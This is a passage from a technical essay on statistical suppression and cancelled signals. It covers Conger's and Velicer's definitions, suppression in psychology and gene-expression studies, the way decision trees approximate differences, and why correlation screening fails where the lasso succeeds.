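Velicer's condition is stricter, because the fraction is larger than $q$ whenever $q$ is between 0 and 1. If the features correlate at 0.60, Conger's condition holds for any $q$ below 0.60 and Velicer's only for $q$ below 0.33. Allison's example, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.20, has a $q$ of 0.50, so it counts as suppression under Conger's condition but not under Velicer's.

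In *Suppression situations in psychological research*, Tzelgov and Henik (1991) extended the analysis to larger regressions. As Pandey and Elliott explain, Tzelgov and Henik distinguish absolute from relative suppression. In absolute suppression, a feature's coefficient rises above the value it has when the feature is alone. In relative suppression, the coefficient rises when another feature is added but stays below that value. Relative suppression needs at least three features.

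Horst's pilots could easily be a relative case. Suppose the mechanical and spatial tests each correlate at 0.50 with success and at 0.50 with each other, while the verbal test correlates at 0.40 with both and at zero with success. The mechanical test's coefficient is 0.50 alone, 0.33 with the spatial test included, and 0.42 when the verbal test is added as well. The verbal test acts as the suppressor Horst described and raises $R^2$ from 0.33 to 0.42. But someone who compared only the final coefficient of 0.42 with the original 0.50 would see no suppression.

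### A sign change in a speech recognition model

Suppression does not require highly correlated features. Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026), in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases*, investigated whether models store common phrases such as "pick up" as single units. In one experiment, they trained a classifier to recognize the word "up" from the internal activations of Whisper, a speech recognition model, then applied it to 1,460 different verb + "up" phrases. A low score means the model represents "up" differently inside the phrase, which they interpret as a sign that it stores the phrase whole.

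They predicted this score from how frequent the phrase is and how predictable "up" is after the verb. These two features correlate at only 0.31, which gives a variance inflation factor of 1.10, far below the usual thresholds for concern. In one version of the experiment, the classifier had also learned to recognize "up" inside longer words. In that version, the score for the part of Whisper that produces the text correlates at −0.022 with frequency and −0.129 with predictability. When both features are in the regression, their coefficients are +0.019 and −0.135, so frequency's coefficient has the opposite sign from its correlation.

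The definitions again give different results here. Including frequency moves the coefficient of predictability further from zero, from −0.129 to −0.135, so frequency is a suppressor under Conger's definition. But the joint $R^2$ is 0.0170, just under the sum of the features' separate $R^2$ values, 0.0171, so there is no suppression under Velicer's.

Houghton and colleagues offer weak evidence for their argument that suppression is hiding a real negative effect of frequency. In their full statistical model, which also adjusts for the duration of the spoken "up", the frequency coefficient is −0.09 without predictability (95 percent interval −0.18 to 0.01) and +0.05 with it (−0.11 to 0.22). Both intervals include zero. Even if frequency had no effect of its own, its correlation with predictability would give it a correlation of about −0.04 with the score, which is more negative than the one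 they observed. Better evidence for a negative effect comes from the main version of the experiment, where the coefficient with predictability included is −0.18 (−0.29 to −0.06). The sign change in the other version could be due to chance.

### Sampling accidents and significance tests

Psychologists have long had the same doubt about suppression in general. *Mapping Statistical Suppression Situations Using Structural Equation Modeling* (Tzelgov and Ben-Simon, 2021) reports that psychologists once regarded it as "statistical noise". *What makes domain knowledge difficult* cites a review that found evidence of suppression in a third of publications in psychology journals.

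That figure is a poor guide to how many of the cases are real, because chance alone produces a lot of suppression under Conger's definition. One of the two equations behind the coefficients can be rearranged as

$$\beta_1 = r_1 - r_{12}\beta_2$$

When the features correlate positively, $\beta_1$ exceeds $r_1$ whenever $\beta_2$ is negative. If the second feature adds nothing to the prediction, its true coefficient is zero. Sampling error will then make the estimate negative in about half of samples, and each of those samples will show suppression. Shieh's rate for enhancement by chance was also one half.

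Weak effects take far more data to distinguish from chance than strong ones. In the table's example of negative suppression, the second coefficient is −0.26, which is two standard errors from zero in a sample of about 75 people. In Allison's example, the second coefficient is −0.06, and it would take a sample of over 1,300 people for it to be two standard errors from zero.

A formal test for suppression can borrow from the analysis of mediation, where one feature affects the target through another. MacKinnon, Krull and Lockwood (2000) point out in *Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect* that the arithmetic is the same for both. A feature's total association with the target, $r_1$, is the sum of a direct part, $\beta_1$, and an indirect part, $r_{12}\beta_2$. In the pilot example, this is 0.44 = 0.69 − 0.25. Statisticians call it inconsistent mediation when the two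 parts have opposite signs, as they do here. In Muniz's example, more intelligent assembly-line workers make fewer errors, but they also get more bored, and bored workers make more errors.

The usual test, named after the sociologist Michael Sobel, divides the indirect part by its approximate standard error. Writing $s_{r}$ and $s_{\beta}$ for the standard errors of $r_{12}$ and $\beta_2$, the test statistic is

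$$z = \frac{r_{12}\beta_2}{\sqrt{r_{12}^2 s_{\beta}^2 + \beta_2^2 s_{r}^2}}$$

With 100 candidates, the indirect part in the pilot example would be about 3.4 standard errors below zero, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

In *Three Approaches to Testing for Statistical Suppression*, Muniz and MacKinnon (2025) compared a mediation test of this kind with one based on Velicer's definition and another based on a condition that Sharpe and Roberts published in 1997. The mediation test performed best overall in their simulations. All three tests gave consistent results on real data, but Muniz and MacKinnon showed mathematically that the tests can conflict in other circumstances, which is to be expected because the definitions themselves conflict.

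*Predicting technostress* (2024), a study of stress from technology, is a typical application. The coefficient of extraversion rose from 0.058 to 0.115 when a measure of emotional balance was added to the regression, and the Sobel test gave a p-value of 0.019. The study also presents the fall in $R^2$ from 0.185 to 0.035 when emotional balance is removed as support for suppression. This is unconvincing, since the same fall would occur if emotional balance were just a good predictor by itself.

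Passing a significance test in one sample is also weaker evidence than predicting new cases. *What makes domain knowledge difficult* used word frequencies to predict how hard knowledge questions are, and found suppression between highly correlated features. The study repeated the analysis with several other methods, including cross-validation, which fits the model on part of the data and tests it on the rest, and ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients. The results were consistent, so the suppression is less likely to be an accident of one unstable regression.

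Even a real suppressor can be much more useful in one population than in another. Pandey and Elliott describe a study by Walker (2003) of education administrators' salaries. The administrators' level of education had almost no correlation with salary, at 0.010 in public institutions and 0.014 in private ones. Adding it to the regression raised $R^2$ from 0.26 to 0.28 in public institutions, but from 0.22 to 0.36 in private ones.

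### Guilt, shame and political views

The best-known reply to the sceptics is a 2004 article by Paulhus, Robins, Trzesniewski and Tracy, who looked for suppression that recurs across samples. One of their examples concerns guilt, shame and aggression among more than 4,000 undergraduates. People who are prone to guilt tend to be prone to shame as well, but the two have opposite relations to aggression. By the figures that Pandey and Elliott report, guilt has a coefficient of −0.13 alone and −0.23 with shame included. Shame has a coefficient of 0.10 alone and 0.21 with guilt included. (Their summary swaps the labels in one place and gives 0.48 as shared variance, but the coefficients only fit if 0.48 is the correlation between guilt and shame.)

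This is reciprocal suppression, and it is far too large to be due to sampling error, since each coefficient would have a standard error of about 0.02 in a sample of 4,000. But the practical gain is small, because the correlations imply a joint $R^2$ of 0.05, compared with 0.03 for the sum of the separate $R^2$ values.

Paulhus and colleagues found the same pattern for self-esteem and narcissism. Self-esteem is associated with less antisocial behavior and narcissism with more, and each association becomes stronger when the regression includes both features. A researcher who measured only self-esteem could easily conclude that it has little relation to antisocial behavior.

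*Social and Economic Political Ideology Consistently Operate as Mutual Suppressors* (Costello and Lilienfeld, 2021) reported a similar result for political views in three samples totaling 1,487 people. Adjusting for either social or economic conservatism strengthened the other's relation to outcomes such as authoritarianism, rigid thinking and seeing the world as dangerous. The two forms of conservatism often occur together, so a single left–right scale would hide much of this effect.

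Replication shows that a pattern is stable, but not what the coefficients mean. In *The Perils of Partialling* (2006), Lynam, Hoyle and Newman use examples from research on aggression and psychopathy to argue that once a regression has removed what one measure shares with another, it is hard to know what the remainder measures. A guilt questionnaire may be a well-tested measure of guilt, but nobody has tested what is left of its scores after removing what they share with shame.

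The remainder is also a noisier measure. The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that is not measurement error. Suppose two questionnaires have the same reliability $\rho$, correlate at $r$, and have unrelated measurement errors. After a regression of one on the other, the reliability of the remainder is

$$\frac{\rho(1 + r^2) - 2r^2}{1 - r^2}$$

With a reliability of 0.80 for each score and the correlation of 0.48 between guilt and shame, the part of the guilt score that remains after removing shame has a reliability of 0.68, which is still usable. If the correlation were 0.70, that reliability would be 0.42, and more than half of the remaining variance would be measurement error.

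## Tables in which the answer is a difference or a ratio

Engineers mount strain gauges in pairs so that the drift cancels, but columns in an ordinary table can share noise just as strongly by accident. Suppose a hospital records each patient's admission and discharge dates and wants to predict costs that depend on the length of stay. If admissions are spread evenly over three years, their dates have a standard deviation of about 316 days. If the lengths of stay have a standard deviation of 5 days and are unrelated to admission date, a linear regression of length of stay on discharge date has an $R^2$ of only 0.00025. Subtracting the admission date from the discharge date gives the length of stay exactly.

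### Sources of shared noise

In tables like this, one column contains a baseline together with the quantity of interest, and another column contains the baseline.

| Columns | What they share | Useful combination |
|---|---|---|
| Admission date and discharge date | the calendar | difference |
| Weight before and after a diet | the person's size | difference |
| Today's blood pressure and an earlier reading | the patient's usual level | difference |
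| A shop's total sales and its sales of one product | the size of the shop | ratio |
| A share price and a market index | movements of the whole market | ratio |
| Two genes measured in one tissue sample | the amount of material, the laboratory batch | ratio |

A person's size adds to both weights, so subtraction removes it. The size of a shop multiplies both sales figures, so removing it takes a division. If $x_1 = k \cdot s$ and $x_2 = k$, where $s$ is the signal and $k$ the shared factor, then

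$$s = \frac{x_1}{x_2} \qquad\quad \log s = \log x_1 - \log x_2$$

A ratio is therefore a difference on a logarithmic scale.

Before-and-after measurements are often a less extreme example than the hospital dates, because an unusually high first reading tends to be followed by a lower one. Suppose patients' usual blood pressures have a standard deviation of 12 units, and each reading varies around the patient's usual level with a standard deviation of 8. The change between two readings then comes entirely from this variation around the usual level, but either reading alone still predicts the change with an $R^2$ of 0.15.

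Haufe and colleagues argue that people commonly think of models with many features as combining independent pieces of information, and overlook that removing shared noise is equally important. In photographs, for example, lighting affects many pixels at once, and a model may need to correct for it even if the lighting has nothing to do with the object in the picture.

### Comparing two genes in one sample

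Gene expression data contain a lot of shared noise. A microarray is a chip that measures how active thousands of genes are in a tissue sample, by how much RNA each has produced. If a laboratory puts more RNA on one chip, or scans it at a brighter setting, nearly all the readings rise together. Samples processed on different days can differ for similar reasons. One remedy is to include the same reference material in every batch. *Quartet RNA reference materials improve the quality of transcriptomic data* describes a version that divides each gene's reading by the same gene's reading in reference samples from that batch.

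Another remedy is to compare two genes within the same sample. Donald Geman and colleagues introduced the best-known method of this kind, the top-scoring pair, in *Classifying Gene Expression Profiles from Pairwise mRNA Comparisons* (2004). It searches all pairs of genes for the one whose order differs most consistently between two classes of samples, such as tumors and normal tissue. As *Top scoring pairs for feature selection in machine learning* defines it, the score of genes $i$ and $j$ is

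$$\Delta_{ij} = \bigl|P(x_i < x_j \mid \text{class 1}) - P(x_i < x_j \mid \text{class 2})\bigr|$$

The classifier then assigns a new sample to a class by checking which of the two genes has the higher reading. If both classes count equally, its accuracy is $(1 + \Delta_{ij})/2$. Multiplying every reading in a sample by the same factor doesn't change the order of the genes, so noise of that kind doesn't affect the prediction. The method also has no coefficients to fit, which is an advantage when a study has thousands of genes and a few dozen patients.

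A widely used colon data set contains measurements of 2,000 genes in 40 tumor samples and 22 normal samples. In *Classification between normal and tumor tissues*, the best single gene classified 54 of the 62 samples correctly (87.1 percent), and the best ratio of two genes classified 58 correctly (93.5 percent). But 2,000 genes form almost 2 million pairs, a thousand times as many candidates, so the best ratio was more likely to score well by chance.

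The best single gene in that comparison is already a good predictor. Arevalillo and Navarro (2011), in *A new method for identifying bivariate differential expression*, discuss a pair from the same data, R88740 and H23544, in which neither gene alone separates tumors from normal tissue. Together they have a top-scoring-pair score of 0.92, which corresponds to an accuracy of 96 percent. This accuracy is biased upward because it was measured on the same samples used to select the pair, after five outliers were removed. The paper uses scatter plots to show that each gene is weak alone, but does not give the single-gene accuracies.

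One gene in a pair can act as a suppressor. Lin, Afsari and colleagues (2009), in *The ordering of expression among a few genes*, call it a pivot, meaning a gene that has similar activity in both classes and serves as a reference for another gene. Their example is a rule that distinguishes two tumors found in the lung, mesothelioma and adenocarcinoma, with about 98 percent accuracy. It diagnoses mesothelioma if the gene KIR2DL3 has a higher reading than ROCK2, the pivot, which differs little between the two tumors. A pivot improves on a fixed threshold only if it rises and falls with the noise in the other gene. The rule's accuracy doesn't prove that ROCK2 does this, because a fixed threshold for KIR2DL3 would work just as well if ROCK2's reading were nearly constant.

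Their study of breast cancer makes it possible to calculate how much a pivot improves accuracy. Of 118 tumors, 25 came from women with an inherited mutation in the gene BRCA1. The gene RNF14 had a lower reading than PPP1CB in all 25, but also in about half of the other tumors, so this comparison alone has an accuracy of 75 percent if both classes count equally. The pivot, TMEM57, has similar readings in both classes. Requiring its reading to lie between the other two still identifies all 25 mutated tumors and wrongly includes only 13 percent of the others, which raises the accuracy to 94 percent.

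A pair is often less accurate on new samples than on those used to choose it. In *Two-transcript gene expression classifiers in the diagnosis and prognosis of human diseases*, Edelman, Toia and colleagues (2009) estimated this loss by leaving out one sample at a time, choosing the pair again, and classifying the sample left out. The table shows four of their eight tasks. The last column, calculated from their sample sizes, gives the accuracy of always guessing the larger class.

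| Task | Gene pair | Same samples | Left-out samples | Larger class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tumors of the digestive tract | PRUNE2, OBSCN | 100% | 97% | 54% |
| Crohn's disease or healthy | TBX21, APOLD1 | 96% | 87% | 58% |
| HIV infection or healthy | GAD1, RHD | 100% | 88% | 86% |
| Colitis with or without transformation | PAK2, FLT3LG | 96% | 83% | 80% |

The first two results are strong. The HIV classifier looked perfect at first but is barely better than guessing that everyone is infected.

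A pair can also fail when a laboratory changes equipment. Lin and colleagues note that the brightness of a spot on a chip depends on the spot's chemistry as well as on the gene's activity. A pivot with the right level on one type of chip may therefore be too high or too low on another. As with the gain error in the strain gauges, the comparison works only while both readings keep the same relation to what they measure.

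### Noise or biology?

Shared noise can make two genes predict a disease only together, though biologists often suspect that such genes take part in the same process. In *Identification of gene interactions associated with disease from gene expression data*, Watkinson, Wang and colleagues (2008) searched for such pairs in 52 prostate tumors and 50 healthy samples. They measured synergy as the information that two genes give about cancer together minus the sum of what each gives alone, with a maximum of 1. RBP1 and EEF1B2 had the highest score, 0.40.

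RBP1 appears in 18 of the 20 highest-scoring pairs. Its partners include GAPDH, UBC and several genes for ribosomes, which make the cell's proteins. In all of these pairs, cancer tends to occur when RBP1 is low and its partner is high. To explain this, Watkinson and colleagues propose that low activity of the ribosomal genes slows the growth of damaged cells and so protects them from becoming cancerous.

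But nearly all cells use GAPDH, UBC and the ribosomal genes, and laboratories often use GAPDH as a reference for the amount of RNA in a sample. These partners could be correcting the RBP1 reading for the sample's quality or mix of cell types, which would explain why so many different genes work as partners. However, the standard normalization should already have removed some of this noise, so the pattern isn't enough to confirm that explanation. A second data set, with 25 tumors and 8 healthy samples, was too small to give a statistically significant score, although its scatter plots looked similar.

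The shape of a pair's scatter plot can at least separate differences from interactions. Dettling, Gabrielson and Parmigiani (2005), in *Searching for differentially expressed gene combinations*, use two scores based on the correlation between the genes. Write $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ for the correlation within each class and $\rho$ for the correlation in all samples together:

$$S_{\text{difference}} = |\rho_0 + \rho_1 - 1.5\rho| \qquad\quad S_{\text{interaction}} = |\rho_1 - \rho_0|$$

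If two genes share noise, they rise and fall together within each class. A difference between the classes shifts one class's points sideways relative to the other's, which weakens the overall correlation and gives a high first score. This score is also high for genes whose sum matters, where the correlations are negative. The second score is high when the genes correlate positively in one class and negatively in the other. One example is a disease that occurs if exactly one of the two genes is active.

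The top-scoring pairs method can miss interactions because it uses only which of two features is larger, which gives no information about how far apart they are. *Discovering Pair-wise Synergies in Microarray Data* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2016) simulated two independent features and a target that depends on their absolute difference, $|x_1 - x_2|$, and the pair scored only 0.04. In real cancer data, the high-scoring pairs from the paper's own method included examples of both the plain difference and the absolute difference.

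### Why a decision tree builds a staircase

A decision tree divides the data by asking about one feature at a time, such as whether sensor 1 reads above zero. Suppose the task is to guess whether the target of the two strain gauges is positive, and that the signal and the drift follow bell curves. The best single split on sensor 1 is at zero. It gives the right answer with a probability of

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(0.0995)}{\pi} \approx 0.53$$

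where 0.0995 is the sensor's correlation with the target. A split at zero on the difference $x_1 - x_2$ is right every time.

On a plot with one sensor on each axis, the true boundary is the diagonal line $x_1 = x_2$. Each split on a single sensor is a vertical or horizontal line, so the tree has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase. Most programs build trees greedily, choosing the split that helps most right away and never revising it. Here, adding the best split on sensor 2 to each half raises accuracy only from 53 to 59 percent. A program that stops when the improvement is too small may never get much further.

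The staircase needs many steps because the signal is small compared with the drift. With steps $w$ units wide, the tree misclassifies roughly $w/10$ of the rows, so steps 1 unit wide give an accuracy of about 90 percent. Covering the range from −15 to 15, which contains nearly all the readings, takes 30 of these steps, each with a region above it and a region below it. An accuracy of 99 percent requires steps 0.1 units wide, so the tree needs 300 steps and 600 regions. At ten rows per region, that would take 6,000 rows. If the standard deviation of the drift were ten times larger, the tree would need ten times as many steps, but the split on the difference would still be perfect.

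Averaging many trees, as a random forest does, smooths the staircase, but each tree still chooses its splits greedily. Arevalillo and Navarro trained a forest of 5,000 trees on the colon data. Neither R88740 nor H23544 was among the 100 genes it ranked as most important, even though the two together separate the classes well.

Gradient boosting, the other common way to combine trees, adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. This makes a difference easier to represent, because some trees can add up to a function that rises with sensor 1 and others to one that falls with sensor 2. But the fitting can be slow. A simplified version refits the two sensors' coefficients in turn, each time to the remaining error. The first fit gives sensor 1 a coefficient of 0.02, and the next gives sensor 2 a coefficient of −0.04. Each round of two fits closes only 4 percent of the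 remaining gap to +1 and −1, so reaching an $R^2$ of 0.99 takes 58 rounds. Boosting is normally slower still, because it takes only a fraction of each step to avoid fitting noise.

### Linear and additive models

A linear regression fits both coefficients at once, so it finds the difference immediately. An additive model, which replaces each coefficient with a curve and predicts $g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2)$, can also represent the difference exactly.

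Neither a linear model nor an additive model can represent a ratio exactly, because the effect of each feature depends on the value of the other. If $x_1$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and $x_2$ is independent and uniform between 0.1 and 1, the best additive model explains 83 percent of the variance of $x_1/x_2$. Taking logarithms of the features and the target turns the ratio into a difference, which a linear model fits perfectly. An additive model can learn the logarithms of the features, but the analyst still has to take the logarithm of the target.

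Taking logarithms works only if the values are positive and the noise multiplies the whole reading. If a microarray's background glow adds a constant to every reading, for example, $\log x_1 - \log x_2$ no longer removes the shared factor exactly.

Classifying whether a ratio exceeds a fixed threshold can be easier than predicting the ratio. When $x_2$ is positive, $x_1/x_2 > c$ is equivalent to $x_1 - c\,x_2 > 0$, so a linear classifier can learn the rule without logarithms.

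### Tests of what models learn unaided

Heaton (2017), in *An Empirical Analysis of Feature Engineering for Predictive Modeling*, tested which combinations of features neural networks, support vector machines, random forests and gradient boosting could learn without help. He generated data in which the target was an exact formula of the features, and counted a model as successful if its mean squared error was at most 0.05. All four models learned the difference of two features, but only random forests and gradient boosting learned the ratio. None learned a ratio of two differences, $(x_1 - x_2)/(x_3 - x_4)$.

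The fixed error limit makes these results hard to compare. The difference in Heaton's data has a variance of 0.17, so a model could meet the limit with an $R^2$ of 0.70. The ratio has a variance of 1.70, so a model needed an $R^2$ of 0.97. The limit was nearly impossible to meet for the ratio of differences, because its denominator can be arbitrarily close to zero and its theoretical variance is infinite. Heaton also did little tuning.

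More importantly, his features were independent of each other. Each one alone has an $R^2$ of 0.5 for the difference, so a greedy tree has a strong signal to use from the first split. The experiment shows that trees can learn to subtract, but not that they can do so when shared noise hides the signal in both features.

Newer models may not need to build a staircase for each table. TabPFN is a neural network trained in advance on millions of synthetic tables. Given a new table, it reads the labeled rows and predicts without further training. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (Hu and Ghelichi, 2026) tested it on synthetic data with two informative columns and 1,500 training rows. With six irrelevant columns, it scored 0.974 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 510 irrelevant columns, the score remained high, and the network still gave the two informative columns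 the most attention.

This is encouraging for tables with many useless columns, but shared noise is a different problem. Hu and Ghelichi also added up to 128 correlated columns without any loss of accuracy, but these were transformed copies of the informative columns, so the model could safely ignore them. If it ignored one of the two strain gauges because the other looked like a copy, it would lose nearly all the signal. A direct test would give TabPFN the two gauges with and without an extra column for their difference. If the extra column didn't improve its predictions, the model would already have learned to subtract.

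Software can also construct the missing column. *Tabular Feature Discovery With Reasoning Type Exploration* (2025) compares six methods for doing this on 51 classification tasks. The clearest case is Balance-Scale, a table that gives the weight on each side of a balance and its distance from the center. The balance tips toward the side where weight times distance is larger, so the answer depends on the difference between two products. A linear model's accuracy was 87.2 percent on the original columns and 100 percent with the features from three of the methods. AutoFeat's features raised accuracy to 89.3 percent, while those from OpenFE and OCTree did not improve it.

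The three successful methods all ask a language model to propose features. A language model can recall the law of the lever from column names like "left weight" and "left distance" without discovering anything in the data, so the perfect scores are weak evidence that these methods would work on tables with unfamiliar or anonymous columns. The gains were also much smaller on most other tables. No method improved the linear model by more than 1.3 percentage points on Adult, a standard data set for predicting income. On Car, a table of car ratings, OpenFE's features cut the linear model's accuracy from 94 to 9 percent, which looks more like a technical failure than the effect of an unhelpful column.

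## Searching thousands of columns for cancelled signals

Ordinary regression has no unique solution when a table has more columns than rows, so analysts with thousands of columns often rank them by correlation with the target and fit a model only to the top of the list. Fan and Lv (2008), in *Sure Independence Screening for Ultra-High Dimensional Feature Space*, proved that under certain conditions, and with enough rows, the top of the list almost certainly includes every column with a nonzero coefficient in the true linear model. This holds even if the number of columns grows exponentially with the number of rows.

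One of Fan and Lv's conditions rules out cancellation by requiring each relevant column's covariance with the target, divided by the column's coefficient, to stay at least a fixed distance from zero. They also simulated data that violate this condition.

### A large coefficient and no correlation

The target in their simulation is

$$y = 5x_1 + 5x_2 + 5x_3 - 15\sqrt{\rho}\,x_4 + \varepsilon$$

All the columns and the noise $\varepsilon$ have a variance of 1. Column $x_4$ correlates at $\sqrt{\rho}$ with every other column, and the other columns correlate at $\rho$ with each other. With $\rho = 0.5$, the coefficient of $x_4$ is −10.6, more than twice the size of the other three. But its covariance with the target is

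$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_4, y) = 5\sqrt{\rho} + 5\sqrt{\rho} + 5\sqrt{\rho} - 15\sqrt{\rho} = 0$$

With the printed coefficients, the covariance between $x_4$ and the response is therefore exactly zero for any $\rho$. At $\rho = 0.5$, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ each have a covariance of $5 + 10\rho - 15\rho = 2.5$ with the response, a correlation of 0.40. The hundreds of irrelevant columns each have a covariance of $15\rho - 15\rho = 0$, so ranking columns by their correlation with the response can't distinguish $x_4$ from them.

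The column $x_4$ is a suppressor, like the empty weight at the depot. Each of the other columns equals $\sqrt{\rho}\,x_4$ plus its own independent variation, so $x_4$ is the noise they share, and its negative coefficient removes that noise. Together, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ have an $R^2$ of 0.24, which rises to 0.97 when $x_4$ is included.

Fan and Lv generated 200 data sets for each combination of rows and columns, and kept about as many columns as there were rows. With 50 rows and 100 columns, the ranking kept all four relevant columns 49 percent of the time, about as often as expected by chance, since it kept half of all the columns. With 1,000 columns and up to 70 rows, it never kept all four.

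They also tried the lasso, a regression that penalizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero. It found all four columns in 92 percent of the data sets with 70 rows and 100 columns, but in none of those with 1,000 columns.

### Screening in rounds

Fan and Lv's remedy is to repeat the screening on whatever the model has not yet explained:

1. Rank the columns by their correlation with the target and keep the top few (16 if there are 70 rows).
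2. Fit a penalized regression such as the lasso to these columns, and select those with nonzero coefficients.
3. Regress the target on the selected columns and compute the residuals.
4. Go back to step 1, with the residuals as the new target and the unselected columns as candidates. Stop before the selected columns outnumber the rows.

Suppose the first round selects only $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$. The regression gives each a coefficient of 1.25 instead of 5, because it can't remove their shared noise. The residual is then $y - 1.25(x_1 + x_2 + x_3)$. Subtracting these three columns gives the residual a covariance of −2.65 with $x_4$, even though $y$ itself has none.

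| Column | Correlation with target | Correlation with residual | Joint $R^2$ with $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_4$ | 0 | −0.49 | 0.97 |
| Any irrelevant column | 0 | −0.35 | 0.39 |

The irrelevant columns also contain $x_4$, so they correlate with the residual too, and $x_4$'s own correlation is only modestly stronger. *Ultrahigh dimensional variable selection* (2008) describes a later version that does not use residuals. It refits the model with the selected columns plus one candidate at a time, and ranks the candidates by how well the enlarged model fits. This separates $x_4$ from the rest more clearly, as the last column of the table shows. The two methods differ even more for the two strain gauges. Once sensor 1 is in the model, the residual's correlation with sensor 2 is only −0.20, but refitting with both sensors raises $R^2$ from 0.01 to 1.

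In Fan and Lv's simulation, iterative screening found all four columns in every data set. This is believable with 70 rows but hard to explain with 20 rows and 1,000 columns, because nearly 80 irrelevant columns would have a sample correlation stronger than 0.40 by chance, and the first round keeps only six candidates.

Iterative screening also depends on selecting a useful column in the first round. If a dataset had 100 rows and the two strain gauges were among 1,000 irrelevant columns, about a third of those columns would have a stronger sample correlation with the target than the gauges' 0.0995. The first round would probably select only irrelevant columns, and the residuals from fitting them would be no more informative than the target.

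### Faithfulness

Statisticians call the assumption that no such cancellation occurs *faithfulness*. The term comes from research on causal diagrams, in which arrows show which variables affect which. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2012) defines data as faithful to a diagram if the diagram implies every independence between variables in the data.

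*Variable selection in high-dimensional linear models* (Bühlmann, Kalisch and Maathuis, 2009) introduces a version of faithfulness for regression called partial faithfulness. Under this condition, if a column and the target are uncorrelated after both are adjusted for some set of other columns, possibly an empty one, then the column's coefficient in the full regression is also zero.

Their PC-simple algorithm relies on this assumption. It discards every column that has no correlation with the target, then every column whose correlation disappears after adjusting for one remaining column, then for two, and so on. Unlike iterative screening, it never reconsiders a column it has discarded.

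Bühlmann and colleagues prove that partial faithfulness holds with probability 1 if the nonzero coefficients are random draws from a continuous distribution and no column is an exact combination of the others. The chance of drawing exactly $-15\sqrt{\rho}$ is zero. But they also give a simple model in which the assumption fails:

$$x_2 = x_1 + e \qquad\quad y = x_1 - x_2 + \varepsilon$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $y = -e + \varepsilon$. Column $x_1$ therefore has no correlation with the target, despite its coefficient of 1.

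This is the depot example with the sign reversed and some noise added. Here $x_1$ is the empty weight, $x_2$ is the weight on the scale and $e$ is the cargo. The depot's coefficients are +1 and −1 because a loaded truck weighs as much as the truck plus its cargo, so they are not random draws. Bühlmann and colleagues note that the same data are faithful to a different diagram, in which $x_1$ and $y$ both affect $x_2$. Nothing cancels in that diagram, since the empty weight and the cargo are two unrelated causes of the scale reading. The argument from random coefficients shows that exact cancellation is very unlikely to happen by coincidence, but it doesn't apply when the structure of the measurements guarantees the zero.

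### Near cancellation

Even coincidental cancellation can cause trouble when it is only approximate, because a small sample can't distinguish a weak correlation from zero. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012) calls the probability-zero argument perhaps the most powerful and frequently used defense of faithfulness. The paper nevertheless studies a stronger assumption, that every correlation the diagram does not force to be zero exceeds some threshold $\lambda$. It argues that an assumption about this strong is nearly necessary to guarantee that a given number of rows will be enough.

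Uhler and colleagues investigated how often this stronger assumption fails. In their smallest example, $x_1$ affects the target directly with coefficient $a$. It also affects $x_2$ with coefficient $b$, and $x_2$ affects the target with coefficient $c$. The covariance of $x_1$ with the target is then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_1, y) = a + bc$$

Suppose the coefficients $a$, $b$ and $c$ are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and each variable has independent noise of variance 1. The possible combinations of coefficients fill a cube. Exact cancellation requires $a = -bc$, and it has probability zero because the combinations that satisfy this equation form a surface with no volume. But the combinations close to that surface form a layer that does have volume, so near-cancellation can occur. Even when $a$ is at least 0.3 in size, the correlation between $x_1$ and the target is weaker than 0.1 about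 6 percent of the time.

The problem grows with the number of variables. Uhler and colleagues found that the set of combinations that fail can be surprisingly large with only 10 variables, an average of two direct connections per variable, and a $\lambda$ of just 0.01. Ten variables form 45 pairs, and each pair can be adjusted for 256 sets of the other variables, which gives 11,520 correlations, many of which could come close to zero.

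This result is a more serious problem for algorithms that reconstruct a whole causal diagram than for ranking, which uses only one correlation per column. The 6 percent figure better indicates the risk for ranking, though it assumes uniform coefficients for convenience. Neither figure is much use when the noise is shared, because measuring a small signal against a large common disturbance normally produces near cancellation.

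### When the lasso succeeds and ranking fails

Cancellation can also make irrelevant columns rank above relevant ones. Wasserman and Roeder (2009), in *High-Dimensional Variable Selection*, give an example with coefficients of 10, −10, 0 and 0, in which the covariances with the target are close to 0, 0, 10 and −10. The example is impossible as printed because it requires $x_1$ to be nearly identical to both $x_2$ and $x_3$, while $x_2$ and $x_3$ are uncorrelated. Lowering the example's three near-perfect correlations to 0.6 makes it possible and gives covariances of 4, −4, 6 and −6, so the two irrelevant columns still have the largest covariances in absolute value.

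Wasserman and Roeder analyze a procedure that splits the data into three parts. The first part produces candidate models, the second chooses among them by cross-validation, and the third tests the chosen model's coefficients. They prove that, given enough rows, the procedure finds the right columns if the candidates come from the lasso or from forward stepwise regression, which adds one column at a time according to its correlation with the current residual. If the candidates come from a ranking, they must also assume that every relevant column ranks high enough to be kept. They warn that a relevant column missing from the table can cause cancellation for all three methods.

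Genovese, Jin and Wasserman (2018), in *Revisiting Marginal Regression*, compare the exact requirements when the target has no noise. Ranking works only if every relevant column has a larger absolute covariance with the target than every irrelevant one. They prove that if the relevant columns correlate with each other at all, some set of coefficients gives one of them zero covariance with the target. Requiring the coefficients to exceed a minimum size, however large, does not prevent this.

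The lasso's main requirement depends on the signs of the coefficients but not on their sizes. The check regresses an irrelevant column on the relevant ones, multiplies each resulting coefficient by the sign of that relevant column's coefficient in the model of the target, and adds up the results. The total must lie between −1 and 1 for every irrelevant column. In Fan and Lv's simulation, this regression gives $x_4$ a coefficient of 0.71 and the other three columns zero. Because $x_4$ has a negative coefficient in the model of the target, the total is −0.71. The lasso should therefore find $x_4$ with enough rows, while a ranking would fail with any number of rows. The lasso's failure with 1,000 columns reflects the small samples.

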